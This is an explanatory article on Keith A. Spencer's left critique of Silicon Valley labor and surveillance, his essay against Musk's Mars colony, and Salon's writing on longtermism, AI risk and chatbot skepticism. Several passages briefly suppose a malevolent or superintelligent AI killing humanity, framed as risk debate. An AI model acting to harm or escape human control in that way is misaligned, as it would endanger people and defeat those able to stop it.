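# Keith A. Spencer on Silicon Valley, tech billionaires and artificial intelligence

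## Who is Keith A. Spencer, and what does his history of Silicon Valley argue?

Keith A. Spencer is a Californian writer and social critic, a former editor at the online magazine Salon and the author of *A People's History of Silicon Valley* (2018). Silicon Valley is the stretch of suburbs south of San Francisco where Apple, Google, Facebook and Intel have their headquarters; the name also refers to the American tech industry as a whole. Spencer criticizes both from the left, explaining the industry by ownership, profit and labor rather than by the character of its founders. He judges tech companies mainly by what they do to workers, tenants and democracy.

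Tech billionaires and their critics also argue about the future of humanity and what artificial intelligence (AI) might do to it. Three terms recur in that argument. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, for example through a pandemic that killed everyone or a worldwide tyranny that never ended. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, for instance by comparing how many lives different charities save for the same money. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters reason that future people matter too, and that there may be far more of them than people alive now.

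Spencer grew up in Arizona, though his father's family had lived in California for about six generations. He studied physics as an undergraduate and taught science and math in San Francisco and Menlo Park. As a journalist, he was editor-in-chief of *The Bold Italic*, a Bay Area culture magazine, and then an editor at Salon. By January 2019 he was managing Salon's technology, science and health coverage, according to *From apricots to Apple* (2019), a Salon interview by executive editor Andrew O'Hehir, who disclosed that he was Spencer's boss. Salon's author note, *Keith A. Spencer*, now describes him as a former senior editor but doesn't say when he left. Al Jazeera's author page, *Keith A Spencer*, also lists The Washington Post, Jacobin, Dissent and SFGate among the places that have published his work. UnHerd, a British opinion site, published his essay "Tech's dark overlords" on 4 February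 2019 and lists it under *Keith A. Spencer*. He has written against Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars, and his Salon archive includes articles on smaller subjects, such as "Against meal kits" and "The Cosmic Crisp apple is not the future."

The title of Spencer's book borrows from Howard Zinn's *A People's History of the United States*, which told the country's history from the point of view of ordinary people. Spencer told Salon that he wanted to write from the side of the workers who make the industry's products and the people it pushed out, including some of his relatives. His grandfather, a native of Mountain View, was evicted from his home in Menlo Park at the age of 90. He and his partner tried moving to Chico, a cheaper town in the Central Valley, where his dementia grew worse. Spencer said venture capitalists moved into the Menlo Park house. He also said that people in the industry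 like to talk about a "tech community," but that nobody from it had stood up for his grandfather.

### From the missions to the microchip

*A People's History of Silicon Valley* (2018) has eight chapters and 227 pages, according to Richland Library's record. The chapters run in roughly chronological order, from "A trip around Silicon Valley" to "Technology or democracy?", and no chapter title mentions AI.

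The trip passes tract houses, strip malls, expressways and industrial parks. Spencer calls Silicon Valley "a great place to raise a car." He contrasts this dull scenery with the wealth the Valley produces, which goes to a narrow group. *In the Bay Area, technology has gone hand in hand with imperialism* (2018), an excerpt from the book published in Salon, reports that men make up 70% of the industry, that Black and Hispanic workers hold only 9% of the jobs at the four biggest companies, and that the pay gap between men and women is much wider in the Valley than nationally. Spencer doubts that corporate diversity programs can fix this, because he thinks the causes go back to the European settlement of Northern California.

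So the story starts again with the Ohlone peoples, about 10,000 of whom lived around San Francisco Bay five hundred years ago. They spoke at least eight languages. They did not farm in the European sense, but they used controlled burns to encourage the plants and animals they ate. Spanish missionaries were surprised that the Ohlone offered food to anyone who came to their homes and recognized no superiors. In the late 18th century the Spanish began forcing the Ohlone into missions, which gained laborers and farmland. The Spanish put them to work, separated the men from the women and lashed those who disobeyed. Epidemics in the 1790s killed hundreds at the missions of San Francisco and Santa Clara.

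Spencer uses this history to question the word "technology." He argues that the idea is European, took on its modern meaning only with the Industrial Revolution, and implies that people with newer tools are more advanced. By 1777 Mission Santa Clara had pigs, chickens, corn and wheat, and the missionaries could not understand why the Ohlone still preferred acorns and trout. Yet by Spencer's account, the Ohlone had kept the region's ecology fairly stable for a thousand years and the newcomers ended that stability, so which group was more advanced depends on what one measures.

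His modern example is the Juicero, a $400 Wi-Fi-connected juicer whose maker raised $120 million from investors, including Google. It squeezed only the company's own sealed packets. A Bloomberg reporter found that a person could squeeze the packets faster by hand, and the company soon ran out of money and closed.

The Juicero story is funny, but perhaps too convenient. A failed product is weak evidence against an industry whose power rests on successful ones, and the Juicero's collapse suggests that customers can sometimes tell good products from bad. The link between the missions and the present workforce is weaker still. The comparison alone doesn't show that conquest two centuries ago led to exclusion in the same valley today. Showing that would require tracing land ownership, schooling and hiring through the years between.

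The microchip part of the story is better supported. The Santa Clara Valley was orchard country within living memory, and Spencer's own family grew apricots, plums and walnuts there. Semiconductor plants came later. The industry now sells itself as the maker of a better future, but the first uses of its chips included weapons. The defense industry was an early backer because it wanted integrated circuits, which are whole electronic circuits on a single chip, for nuclear missiles aimed at the Soviet Union.

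### Programmers who expect to be founders

The third chapter, "Tech 1.0," covers the years before the internet, and Spencer begins his account of labor with the computer companies of that period. He asks why programmers so rarely formed unions. In *Why so many tech workers worship their CEOs* (2018), an excerpt published by Salon, he argues that they mistakenly identified with the owners. He draws on the social critics John and Barbara Ehrenreich's idea of a "professional-managerial class," employees who live on wages like other workers but feel closer to the owners. He adds that many tech employees also see themselves as future founders, and that companies encourage this belief because it keeps unions out.

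Spencer uses Daniel Kottke as a cautionary tale. Kottke was Steve Jobs's close friend in college, shared a house with him and worked for Apple when the company was still in a garage. As an hourly employee, he had no stock options. Before Apple went public, another engineer, Rod Holt, proposed that he and Jobs each give Kottke some of their own and offered to match whatever Jobs gave, but Jobs said he would give zero.

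In 1992 Apple's managers told 30 programmers to rewrite a million lines of code within a year. The product manager, Michael Tchao, sometimes came home around midnight after 16 hours of meetings and cried. That December one programmer on the team had a breakdown, attacked his roommate and went to jail; another, 30-year-old Ko Isono, killed himself. Spencer cites these events alongside an Apple employee who told the anthropologist Jan English-Lueck that she and her colleagues had felt they were changing the world. He thinks a shrewd employer can use that feeling to get people to work unpaid hours.

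His best evidence is the US Justice Department's discovery in 2010 that tech executives, including Jobs and Google's Eric Schmidt, had colluded in 2005 to hold down engineers' pay. They shared wage data and agreed not to recruit from one another's companies. Spencer puts the workers' losses at $9 billion; they settled a class action in 2015 for $415 million. The case matters more to his argument than the long hours do, because a programmer may choose to work all night for a product she believes in, but employees had no say in a secret agreement that kept other employers from calling them.

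The figures for profit per employee are weaker evidence, and Spencer's own account of the smartphone gives reason to distrust them. In its 2013 fiscal year Apple made $460,000 per employee, Google $270,000 and Facebook $236,000. Spencer treats the gap between these sums and a programmer's salary as a sign of how much the companies take. But the calculation counts only people on the company's own payroll. Some of Apple's profit came from its brand and patents, and some from factory workers at other firms, yet the calculation credits all of it to Apple's own employees, such as programmers and shop assistants.

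Spencer grants that programmers earn comparatively high wages. A 1983 Associated Press article he quotes cited good pay and benefits at firms such as Hewlett-Packard as one reason unions made no headway. Spencer calls this paternalism, but it could also mean that many engineers had considered their pay and benefits and found them acceptable. The wage agreements show that engineers were paid less than they would have been in an open market, but not that they had misunderstood their position.

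### The web, the phone and the unseen watcher

The fourth chapter, "The Web displaces everything," extends the harm to people who never worked in tech. Historicly, a history podcast on which Spencer was a guest, reports that rents rose when the companies set up their offices, and that many residents without rent control or other protection moved far away or became homeless. By that account, the blame is more divided than the book's subtitle, "How the Tech Industry Exploits Workers, Erodes Privacy and Undermines Democracy," might suggest, since companies brought the highly paid newcomers but lawmakers decided whether tenants had any protection.

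Spencer criticizes social media companies for working to make it normal to share the details of daily life, because the longer people look at a screen, the more money the companies can make from them. He told Salon in 2019 that ten years earlier he would have found it strange for someone to share a picture of their breakfast. This business, in which firms record what people do and profit from the record, is usually called surveillance capitalism. Spencer remembered a speaker at a Stanford conference in 2005 who had warned of a "participatory panopticon," a version of the prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching, except that people hand over the information themselves. Users lose privacy and, Spencer thinks, some of their sense of who they are, since they learn to treat themselves as brands. The publisher's summary of his book also connects the companies' policies with the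 rise of far-right nationalist parties, though it qualifies the link with "perhaps."

The smartphone chapter covers the widest geographic range. On Historicly, Spencer traced the phone from the mines in Congo where workers dig its minerals to the people who manufacture it in Taiwan and the warehouse staff who help distribute it in England. His interview with Salon adds the Foxconn factories in China, which make many of Apple's products under harsh conditions. This is probably the part of the book that shows most plainly who benefits and who is harmed, because the buyer never meets the miner and can't learn anything about the mine from the phone's price. In the book site Litsy's *A People's History of Silicon Valley*, a reader who recommended the book took away this point, along with the low pay of gig workers.

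Spencer also considers how the devices' designs reflect what their makers want from owners. A front-facing phone camera encourages people to photograph themselves. The Apple Watch counts steps even if its owner never requested it, which he connects with "computationalism," the belief that counting everything one does is good in itself.

### Cars, snacks and the promise of progress

Spencer told Salon that the car and snack food industries "are not really fundamentally different than the tech industry." In his view, all three exist to make money and will do what it takes. Tech differs in its reputation, much of which comes from its name. Western societies treat technology and progress as the same thing, so people see the tech industry's products as progress in a way they don't see a new flavor of potato chip. The industry gets this credit even when a particular company is underpaying its workers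 or weakening democratic institutions.

The promise hides an ordinary business, and Spencer thinks it also hides a political loss. After the Cold War, he argues, many people came to believe there was no alternative to liberal capitalism, and young people who wanted to change the world put their hopes in start-ups because politics seemed to offer no hope. He has met many who studied business and tech for that reason. He said that in their place he would have studied politics or art.

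Spencer's comparison with snack companies fits tech companies' motives but not their reach, as he partly admits. In the same conversation he called the internet of the social media age a mixture of printing press, telephone, encyclopedia, television and more, with no real precedent. If so, a company that controls it can affect a democracy in ways a snack company cannot, even if their motives are the same. The comparison is more useful as advice about trust, since a reader who accepts it will believe a tech founder's predictions about as much as a car advertisement.

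Spencer also sometimes emphasizes character over structure. He told O'Hehir that Jobs "was probably a sociopath to some degree," which explains Apple by one man's temperament, the kind of explanation that a history from below is meant to replace.

### Remedies and objections

Spencer's clearest remedy is unionization. He ends his account of the wage agreements by saying that such cases show how much tech workers would gain from a union. In the April 2019 article *Silicon Valley, once a bastion of libertarianism, sees a budding socialist movement*, Spencer and Karlis (2019), colleagues at Salon, described attempts to unionize at two companies. Employees at Kickstarter, a crowdfunding platform, planned to form what would be the first union of white-collar staff at a major tech company. Lanetix, a start-up, fired 15 engineers who wanted to unionize and ended up paying them $775,000 after the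 National Labor Relations Board stepped in.

Some of the workers they interviewed had stopped thinking like founders. Darby Thomas, a product designer who had campaigned for a San Francisco tax on wealthy businesses to fund services for homeless people, felt "closer to homelessness than a jackpot liquidation." Areeb Ahmad, who worked in online advertising, wanted action against Google and Facebook as monopolies. Tanuja Gupta, who organized Google employees against forced arbitration, avoided giving her movement a political label. The article reports these proposals as the workers' own, and some would help a wider range of people than others. A programmers' union could win back some of the pay lost to the wage agreements, but it would have done little for a 90-year-old tenant in Menlo Park, and it is hard to see how it would help a miner in Congo.

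Most of the book's praise came from people who already shared its outlook. O'Hehir, who was Spencer's boss, called it "an important intervention." Upstream (2018), a podcast critical of mainstream economics, praised Spencer for looking beyond a few notorious firms such as Uber to the whole industry. Its producer, Robert R. Raymond, recorded the conversation with Spencer at Salon's San Francisco office, according to P2P Foundation's *Upstream Podcast*.

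In The New York Times, Gary Kamiya called Malcolm Harris's *Palo Alto*, a Marxist history of the same region, "a work of grand theory" posing as history, in which capitalism is the root of every evil. *The ugly side of Silicon Valley* (2023), published by the San Francisco news site 48 Hills, quoted the review with disapproval. A hostile reader would probably say the same of Spencer's history, and the criticism is partly fair, because his stages, from the missions to the smartphone, have much the same shape, with a few people at the top gaining and many below them suffering. When O'Hehir asked whether tech had caused the breakdown of social ties or merely profited from it, Spencer conceded that the world was bound to become far more unequal even without the industry, which he said had made the problem worse. That fair-minded answer shows that he doesn't blame everything on Silicon Valley,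 but it moves most of the blame to the wider economy, which is roughly where Kamiya thought Harris had put it.

A second objection is that Spencer's own evidence covers what people lost with some care but barely covers what they gained. Programmers earned salaries of around $100,000, and billions of people chose to use free search, maps and messages. These gains don't excuse a secret wage agreement or a dangerous mine. But judging his larger claim, that the industry has passed itself off as progress, requires weighing the gains against the losses.

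## Why does Spencer oppose Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars?

Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 and wants it to build a self-sustaining settlement on Mars. In September 2017 he announced that the company's first cargo ships would fly there by 2022. Spencer responded the next month with *Against Mars-a-Lago*, a Salon essay whose title plays on Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's private club in Florida. Carrigan (2020) quoted the essay at length in *What will it be like to work on Elon Musk's Mars colony?* and called it "absolutely spot on."

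### A hotel where the employer owns the air

Spencer first asks how a settlement on Mars could pay for itself. He rules out trade because shipping goods between planets costs far too much, and Mars has no industry and no obvious minerals that Earth lacks. The money would therefore have to come from passengers. Musk had suggested a ticket price of $200,000, provided a million people would buy one, and had promised that the trip would be "fun." Spencer concluded that Musk was planning a luxury resort for the rich.

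A resort needs staff, even with a lot of automation, and Spencer expects its owner to want to pay them as little as possible. He asks readers to imagine a housekeeper who has signed away years of her life to work there. Her employer controls her food, water, energy, communications and oxygen. If it harasses her or cuts her pay, she has no government to complain to. Spencer thinks such a job could become indentured servitude, in which a worker owes an employer years of labor, or even slavery. He calls Musk's vision "inherently authoritarian."

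This part of the argument holds even if Musk is generous and kind, because the housekeeper would still depend on her employer's goodwill. Spencer also speculates about Musk's personality, which adds nothing to a case about ownership. The argument applies beyond the hotel too. *Musk and Bezos Offer Humanity a Grim Future in Space Colonies*, a later opinion piece in Scientific American, describes a settler who borrowed the fare and now lives in a town where the company owns the buildings, the water and the air. According to Noema's *Destination Mars*, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, Starship, could itself serve as the first permanent human facility on Mars, in which case the company that sold settlers their tickets would also be their landlord.

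Spencer's claim that Mars would be a resort for the rich is the weaker part of his argument. Many American homeowners could raise the $200,000 fare by selling their house, and a million such passengers would not all be "the richest among us." Musk also said he wanted to build a permanent city. But Spencer's argument would lose little without the resort claim, because a settler who had sold everything to pay for the trip would depend on the company more than a rich tourist with a return ticket.

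Legally, Spencer is wrong that there would be no government. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a nation on Earth remains responsible for what its people and companies do on other worlds. The terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, call Mars a "free planet" beyond the authority of any government on Earth, but a company can't cancel a treaty that way. The law would be hard to enforce on Mars, though. Scientific American points out that a government's only real weapon might be to stop the supply ships, which could kill the workers it was trying to protect. SpaceX has said it wants Martians to govern themselves by direct democracy, voting on laws without representatives. That would answer Spencer's objection only if residents could enforce a vote against whoever owned the oxygen plant.

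### Why trust NASA more than a company?

Spencer claims that every private corporation that became a colonizing power brought ruin to everyone except its shareholders. His example is the East India Company, the British trading firm that in 1765 forced the Mughal emperor to sign an agreement making it the effective ruler of Bengal. It collected taxes there, and by the early 19th century its private army had more than 200,000 men. Musk had suggested that a private foundation, rather than a company, might run Mars. Spencer replies that a foundation isn't a democracy either, and that big ones such as the Gates Foundation often do what their rich donors want.

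Bengal is a poor comparison for Mars, which has nobody to conquer or tax. Spencer's own history of California also complicates the lesson. The missions that confined and lashed the Ohlone belonged to the Spanish church and crown, so a colony can be brutal without shareholders. Small settlements are probably better comparisons. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance*, an article published by Marine Corps University, uses political order in small colonial settlements to propose three models of how authoritarian rule might develop in space. Spencer himself makes a closer comparison with a West Virginia coal town, where the writer Thomas Frank saw a T-shirt reading "Mine it union or keep it in the ground."

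He also contrasts Musk's plan with the Apollo Moon landings and the International Space Station, which he regards as exploration for humanity's sake. That is too generous to the government, since the Apollo program was largely an attempt to beat the Soviet Union and the space shuttle flew military missions. The difference between NASA and SpaceX is accountability. An astronaut on a NASA mission also breathes air that her employer supplies, but the agency answers to an elected government, and she can take it to court when she gets home.

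The line between public and private space exploration has blurred. Spencer complains that Barack Obama moved NASA toward buying flights from private companies, including SpaceX's supply runs to the space station, and that Mike Pence, then vice president, wanted American business to have a permanent presence in orbit. A public expedition to Mars might therefore travel on Musk's ships. Spencer's argument would then depend on who owned the base and employed the people in it.

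### Explore, or stay home?

Spencer calls himself a space enthusiast but rejects the private colonization of Mars. He ends his essay by adapting the miners' slogan: "Explore Mars democratically, or keep it in the sky." The word "explore" leaves open whether he would want a permanent settlement even under a democratic government.

*Keep the Red Planet Red*, which the socialist magazine Jacobin published earlier in 2017, is more explicit. It accepts colonizing Mars as long as Musk has no part in it. Spencer has written for Jacobin and the two essays have much in common, but that doesn't establish that he wrote both, so its position may not be his. A passage quoted in Paste's *Mars Colonization is the Wrong Kind of Progress* describes colonization as a social policy that needs political consensus and a plan for keeping the colony democratic and equal.

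Tom Syverson, who wrote the Paste article, agreed with all this but still thought it premature. He found it hard to justify a colony on Mars while poor people on Earth go without medicine. Others on the left disagree. *Gray Mars*, a Blood Knife article about billionaires in space, says Leigh Phillips argued in Jacobin that humanity has a duty to expand to Mars. Spencer returned to the subject at least once, in "Authoritarian capitalism — in space!", which Salon lists on its *Topic* page on SpaceX.

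### A spare planet as insurance

Spencer's essay never discusses Musk's usual reason for settling Mars. Musk said in 2016 that if people stay on Earth forever, "some eventual extinction event wipes us out," so they should learn to live on other planets.

*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, defends this reasoning against The Economist, which had dismissed such fears as "claptrap." The post puts the natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at no more than about one in a million a year, because the average mammal species lasts about a million years. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers are much more likely, and people keep inventing new ones. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, so even a small reduction in the risk would be worth a lot. If people lived on two planets,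 a disaster that emptied one would leave survivors on the other. The post estimates that this would at least halve the total risk, assuming the yearly risk stayed the same.

That estimate depends on each disaster striking only one planet. Suppose, for illustration, that each planet has a 1% chance per century of losing everyone. If the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both planets in the same century would be 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. But if nine-tenths of the risk came from disasters that would strike both, a second planet would lower the risk of extinction only from 1% to about 0.9%. The post's author concedes that a malevolent AI would be unlikely to spare one of the planets.

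The settlement would also have to survive without Earth. Another article in Scientific American estimates that putting a million people on Mars within a century would take about 7,000 passenger trips and more than 50,000 cargo flights carrying food. A city that depended on those flights would not outlast Earth by long. One commenter on the Oxford post noted that even Antarctica, where people can breathe, has no self-supporting colony. Another argued that even after a nuclear war and a massive pandemic, Earth would be a paradise compared with Mars.

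The author answered that the long voyage would act as a quarantine, and that a refuge could help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. Learning to build sealed habitats for Mars might also lead to better shelters on Earth. But the author admitted that shelters on Earth would cost far less, that a base on the Moon would have nearly the same advantages, and that it was unclear whether space refuges were the best use of the money.

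None of this helps the housekeeper, but the insurance argument does challenge another premise, the one behind "keep it in the sky", that no settlement is better than an undemocratic one. The author thinks even fairly large inequalities might be acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of extinction, since everybody would share the benefit. That is plausible for inequality of wealth, but much less so if one company holds unchecked power over the people it keeps alive. If Earth died, that company's settlement would be all that was left of humanity, and a permanent tyranny there would itself count as an existential catastrophe. So anyone who wants Mars as insurance has a reason to care, as Spencer does, about who governs it.

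The same argument would support a settlement built by a public agency, so it counts against Spencer only if the alternative to Musk's colony is no colony.

### Could a company do it at all?

In March 2021 Musk wrote on Twitter that he was "accumulating resources to help make life multiplanetary." Jacobin's *We Don’t Need Elon Musk to Explore the Solar System* (2021) responded that he was right to dream of it, but that colonizing space would take millennia and only the public sector could do it.

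This supports Spencer's view of who should go to Mars but weakens his warning, which depends on Musk's business plan working. If no company can settle the planet, nobody will end up cleaning rooms in the private colony he fears. Spencer's own economic argument also gives reason to doubt the plan, because a colony with nothing to export has little to offer investors.

SpaceX's record is some evidence that private companies can do more than Jacobin acknowledged. According to Noema's *The Mars Delusion*, launching a kilogram on the space shuttle in the 1980s cost more than $54,000, and SpaceX has cut that to around $1,500, partly with money from government contracts. But cheap launches solve only the problem of transport. Someone would still have to keep paying for the colony for decades or longer with no prospect of a return.

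A very rich man might fund a Mars settlement. When a commenter doubted the economics of settling space, the Oxford post's author suggested that one wealthy person's hobby could be a business model, though a "narrow and fragile" one. A founder prepared to lose money on Mars would not fit Spencer's picture of an owner squeezing wages for profit. But he would still control the oxygen, and the residents would also have to worry that he might lose interest.

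### What became of the 2022 flights

SpaceX sent no cargo to Mars in 2022. In September 2024 it announced that its first uncrewed Starships would leave for Mars in 2026, in one of the launch windows that open about every 26 months. By May 2025 Musk gave SpaceX a 50% chance of being ready, provided it first showed that it could refuel a Starship in orbit. In February 2026 he put Mars off by "about five to seven years" to concentrate on the Moon, which he had called a distraction the year before.

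*SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) reported in October that Starship had since reached orbit but still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars. Spencer never questioned the 2022 date, which is a little surprising because he compares tech companies with carmakers and might have treated the date as advertising. The delay makes his warning about who would own the air less urgent without refuting it, and gives governments more time to write rules.

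SpaceX has meanwhile gained power on Earth. International Business Times UK noted in November 2026 that SpaceX had owned xAI, the developer of the Grok AI models, since that February. Musk, who has warned about the dangers of AI, now has rockets, a satellite internet service and an AI developer in one company. Better AI could weaken Spencer's assumption that a resort on Mars would need many human workers, since robots might do jobs such as housekeeping. But the remaining residents would be no freer, particularly if the company that owned their air also supplied the software that rationed it and their only communications network.

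## What have Spencer and Salon's other writers said about AI and longtermism?

Two months before his essay on Mars, Spencer wrote about another workplace in space. Salon's *“Tacoma,” the next video game from “Gone Home” creators* (2017) introduced a game about what the magazine called the "space precariat," workers in space with no job security. In the game, a contractor boards an abandoned space station to recover its AI. Salon's topic page *Artificial Intelligence* lists the article under Spencer's byline as "The gig economy goes to space."

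The article opens by tracing video games back to early computers that the Department of Defense funded, partly to simulate a nuclear conflict with the Soviet Union. It adds that over 18 years the Army had paid for 41 shooting games in its "America's Army" series, which served partly as recruitment tools. Spencer's book made a similar point about microchips and missiles a year later. This point is about who pays for computers and doesn't show what he thinks a very capable AI would do.

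No signed article or interview has turned up in which Spencer discusses ChatGPT, effective altruism or longtermism. The closest is probably his complaint about "STEM supremacy," the belief that science, technology, engineering and math are better than other kinds of knowledge. He told Salon in 2019 that his fellow physics students had thought that understanding physics meant understanding the whole world. He explained this with an idea from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, that where religion no longer gives everyone a common point of reference, many people have only science and math left. Spencer said that scientists feel free to comment on world affairs, but he doubted that every historian felt able to comment on particle physics.

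Spencer made this complaint about undergraduates and the campaign to teach coding in elementary schools. He didn't apply it to longtermists, though it could easily be extended to them because they put numbers on the value of future lives. It would also be a poor argument against anyone's view of AI, since an arrogant physicist can still be right.

Spencer's part in Salon's coverage as an editor is almost as hard to determine. He was running its technology and science coverage in January 2019, but Salon's best-known attacks on longtermism came out more than three and a half years later. Nothing connects him with commissioning or editing those articles or Salon's pieces against ChatGPT.

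### Torres and the arithmetic of the future

Émile P. Torres, an intellectual historian, wrote Salon's attacks on longtermism. "Understanding 'longtermism'" appeared in August 2022, the same month the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book-length case for longtermism. Musk recommended the book as "a close match for my philosophy." *Selling longtermism* (2022) followed in September.

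Some rough numbers illustrate the reasoning Torres criticizes. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for another 800,000 years, which would give humanity roughly the lifespan of an average mammal species, about 100 trillion people would still be to come. If every future life counts as much as a present one, a project that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth 100 million lives on average, 100 times as many as a charity certain to save a million people alive today.

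Torres describes a far larger future in Salon, in which humanity radically enhances itself, colonizes the universe and simulates huge numbers of digital people on planet-sized computers. Dyson swarms, fleets of energy collectors around stars, would power the computers. With that many possible lives at stake, almost any present sacrifice can seem worthwhile if it makes such a future slightly more likely.

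Torres had already raised this worry about Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021). Tallinn had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario, and Torres asked why. One possible reason was that the very rich might expect to escape the worst. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had reported that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some "apocalypse insurance," such as a bunker. But Torres thought the deeper reason was longtermism. If the goal is to protect humanity's potential over millions of years, a disaster that kills a great many people but leaves enough survivors to rebuild is only a setback.

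The essay traces this way of thinking to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Tallinn and Musk both gave the institute large sums. Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, supports Torres's reading where it describes even the worst disasters in history, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life."

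The donations show that rich men found the idea appealing, which helps explain its influence, but they aren't evidence that it is false. Tallinn's remark is true in a narrow sense, because climate change could kill millions of people without threatening the survival of the species. Torres's objection applies only to someone who concludes that climate change is not a priority because it is not an existential risk.

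*Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, answers two essays that Torres published as Phil Torres. Its central charge is that Torres "misportrays longtermism." The dispute is largely about how much longtermism commits a person to. Someone can hold that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority while giving to malaria charities and refusing to sacrifice anyone alive now. The arithmetic above needs stronger premises. One is that a life that never begins is a loss on the same scale as a death. The other is that multiplication can be trusted even when the probabilities are tiny and nobody can measure them. Many people who care about their great-grandchildren would reject both.

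Torres's September article can be read as an answer to this defense. Torres argues that effective altruists worry a good deal about putting people off their brand, and that most people would find the full vision of digital populations and colonized galaxies hard to take. If so, the modest version may be partly a sales pitch. Torres draws on discussions on the EA Forum, described in the article as a place where effective altruists talk to each other rather than to the public.

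That evidence isn't very strong. Every movement thinks about how to present itself, and anyone can read the forum. The reply to Torres is explicitly for newcomers rather than regular readers, so at least some members used the site to explain themselves to outsiders. The charge would be more serious if leading longtermists denied in public what they argued for elsewhere, but Bostrom had published his calculations about colonizing space in an academic journal in 2003.

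The same article criticizes "earning to give," the advice that some people should take highly paid work, on Wall Street or even at a petrochemical company, and donate much of their pay. This criticism soon looked prescient, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous person to have followed the advice, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His case is a good reason to distrust people who say that their good causes excuse how they make their money, but it has much less to do with whether future people matter.

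In 2023 Torres made a broader case against effective altruism and longtermism in *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, an interview with Current Affairs editor Nathan J. Robinson. Torres argued that both had dystopian tendencies and that the movement's ideas for improving the world could make it much worse.

### "Will a super AI kill us all? Maybe"

Torres also wrote a Salon article with this title. It appears on a later page of Salon's *Artificial Intelligence* list, just below the magazine's first pieces on ChatGPT, so it probably dates from 2022. Readers who knew Torres only as an opponent of longtermism might have expected the answer to its question to be no.

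There is no contradiction in the "maybe," because whether a machine could kill everyone depends on machines and the people who build them, while longtermism concerns how bad that would be and how much to give up to prevent it. A 1% chance of killing all of the about eight billion people alive now amounts to 80 million deaths on average, which is a reason for alarm even if future generations count for nothing.

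The two ways of counting diverge when the effect on the risk is very small. If only living people count, the project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth about 8,000 lives, roughly what a good public health program might save. On the longtermist figures above, it is worth 100 million. A critic of longtermism can therefore support strict safety rules for AI, and spending a good deal on them, without letting a minute reduction in risk outweigh the needs of people alive today.

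Salon had no consistent position on the danger of AI. In the years before ChatGPT, it ran "What AI researchers fear most," an article from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. It also ran "Who's afraid of the A.I. wolf?" and illustrated another piece, "They're warning of robots," with a picture of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones.

### The case against the chatbots

Jeffrey Lee Funk, a technology consultant, and Gary N. Smith, an economist at Pomona College, were among Salon's most frequent writers on AI. Of the 24 entries on the page that lists Torres's article, they wrote five together and Smith wrote a sixth alone. Their titles include "AI chatbots can write, but can't think," "Chatbots are having a Tulipmania moment," "The ChatGPT grift" and "No, AI won't change Big Pharma." The page also lists a piece from The Conversation, "ChatGPT is great — you're using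 it wrong."

Smith has long argued that such programs find statistical patterns in text without knowing what the words refer to. That was a reasonable explanation of what users saw in early 2023, when chatbots wrote fluent paragraphs but invented sources and got simple sums wrong.

The claim that AI "can't think" has proved a poor guide to what it can do. In July 2025 AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. The year before, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had written its Olympiad solutions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Smith had good reason to point out that chatbots produce fluent nonsense, but a proof checker rejects it. Someone could still insist that the system understands nothing, as a claim about its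 inner life, but can no longer use that claim to predict what work it can do.

This also bears on Torres's "maybe." Readers who trusted Funk and Smith can no longer dismiss a deadly superintelligence as a remote worry on the grounds that chatbots are only clever imitators of text. The proofs don't show that such a system would harm anyone. That would depend on its goals and on who could stop it.

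A narrower version of the doubt remains. Mathematics suits AI partly because a machine can check the answer, but much of what a business wants from an employee can't be checked that way.

Doubts about AI's economic value have held up better than doubts about whether it can think. Writing code faster doesn't by itself give a company more to sell. Someone must still decide what is worth building, and customers have only so much use for new software. A company that counts lines of AI-written code as if they were finished products is engaged in AI hype, because it claims more for AI than the evidence supports.

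Something similar may be true of drugs. Testing them is especially slow, because companies must try them on people and wait. An AI that proposes ten times as many promising molecules doesn't make a clinical trial ten times faster. Even so, "won't change Big Pharma" was probably too sweeping, since better candidates could mean fewer failed trials.

The comparison with tulips mixes up AI's usefulness with its price. In the 1630s Dutch speculators bid up the price of tulip bulbs until the market collapsed, and the bulbs had little use except to grow tulips. More than a billion people now use AI, so the comparison is wrong about its usefulness. It may still hold for the price, because investors can overpay for something useful, as many did with British railways in the 1840s.

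## Does talk of AI extinction serve tech companies and distract from present harms?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they continued building AI. Many people on the left concluded that the warning was good for business. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru saw it as a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to talk about misinformation, biased output and lost privacy instead. Spencer is not known to have made these criticisms. But he told Salon that the tech industry is no different from carmakers and snack companies, and if that is true, there is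 as much reason to be suspicious of founders' warnings as of their promises.

People outside the left also make this argument. The editors of Nature made it in 2023, and Ted Cruz and JD Vance have used versions of it on the American right. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also used a version, saying that AI's current problems deserved full attention. A Meta executive would have little reason to dismiss talk of extinction if it served tech companies in general.

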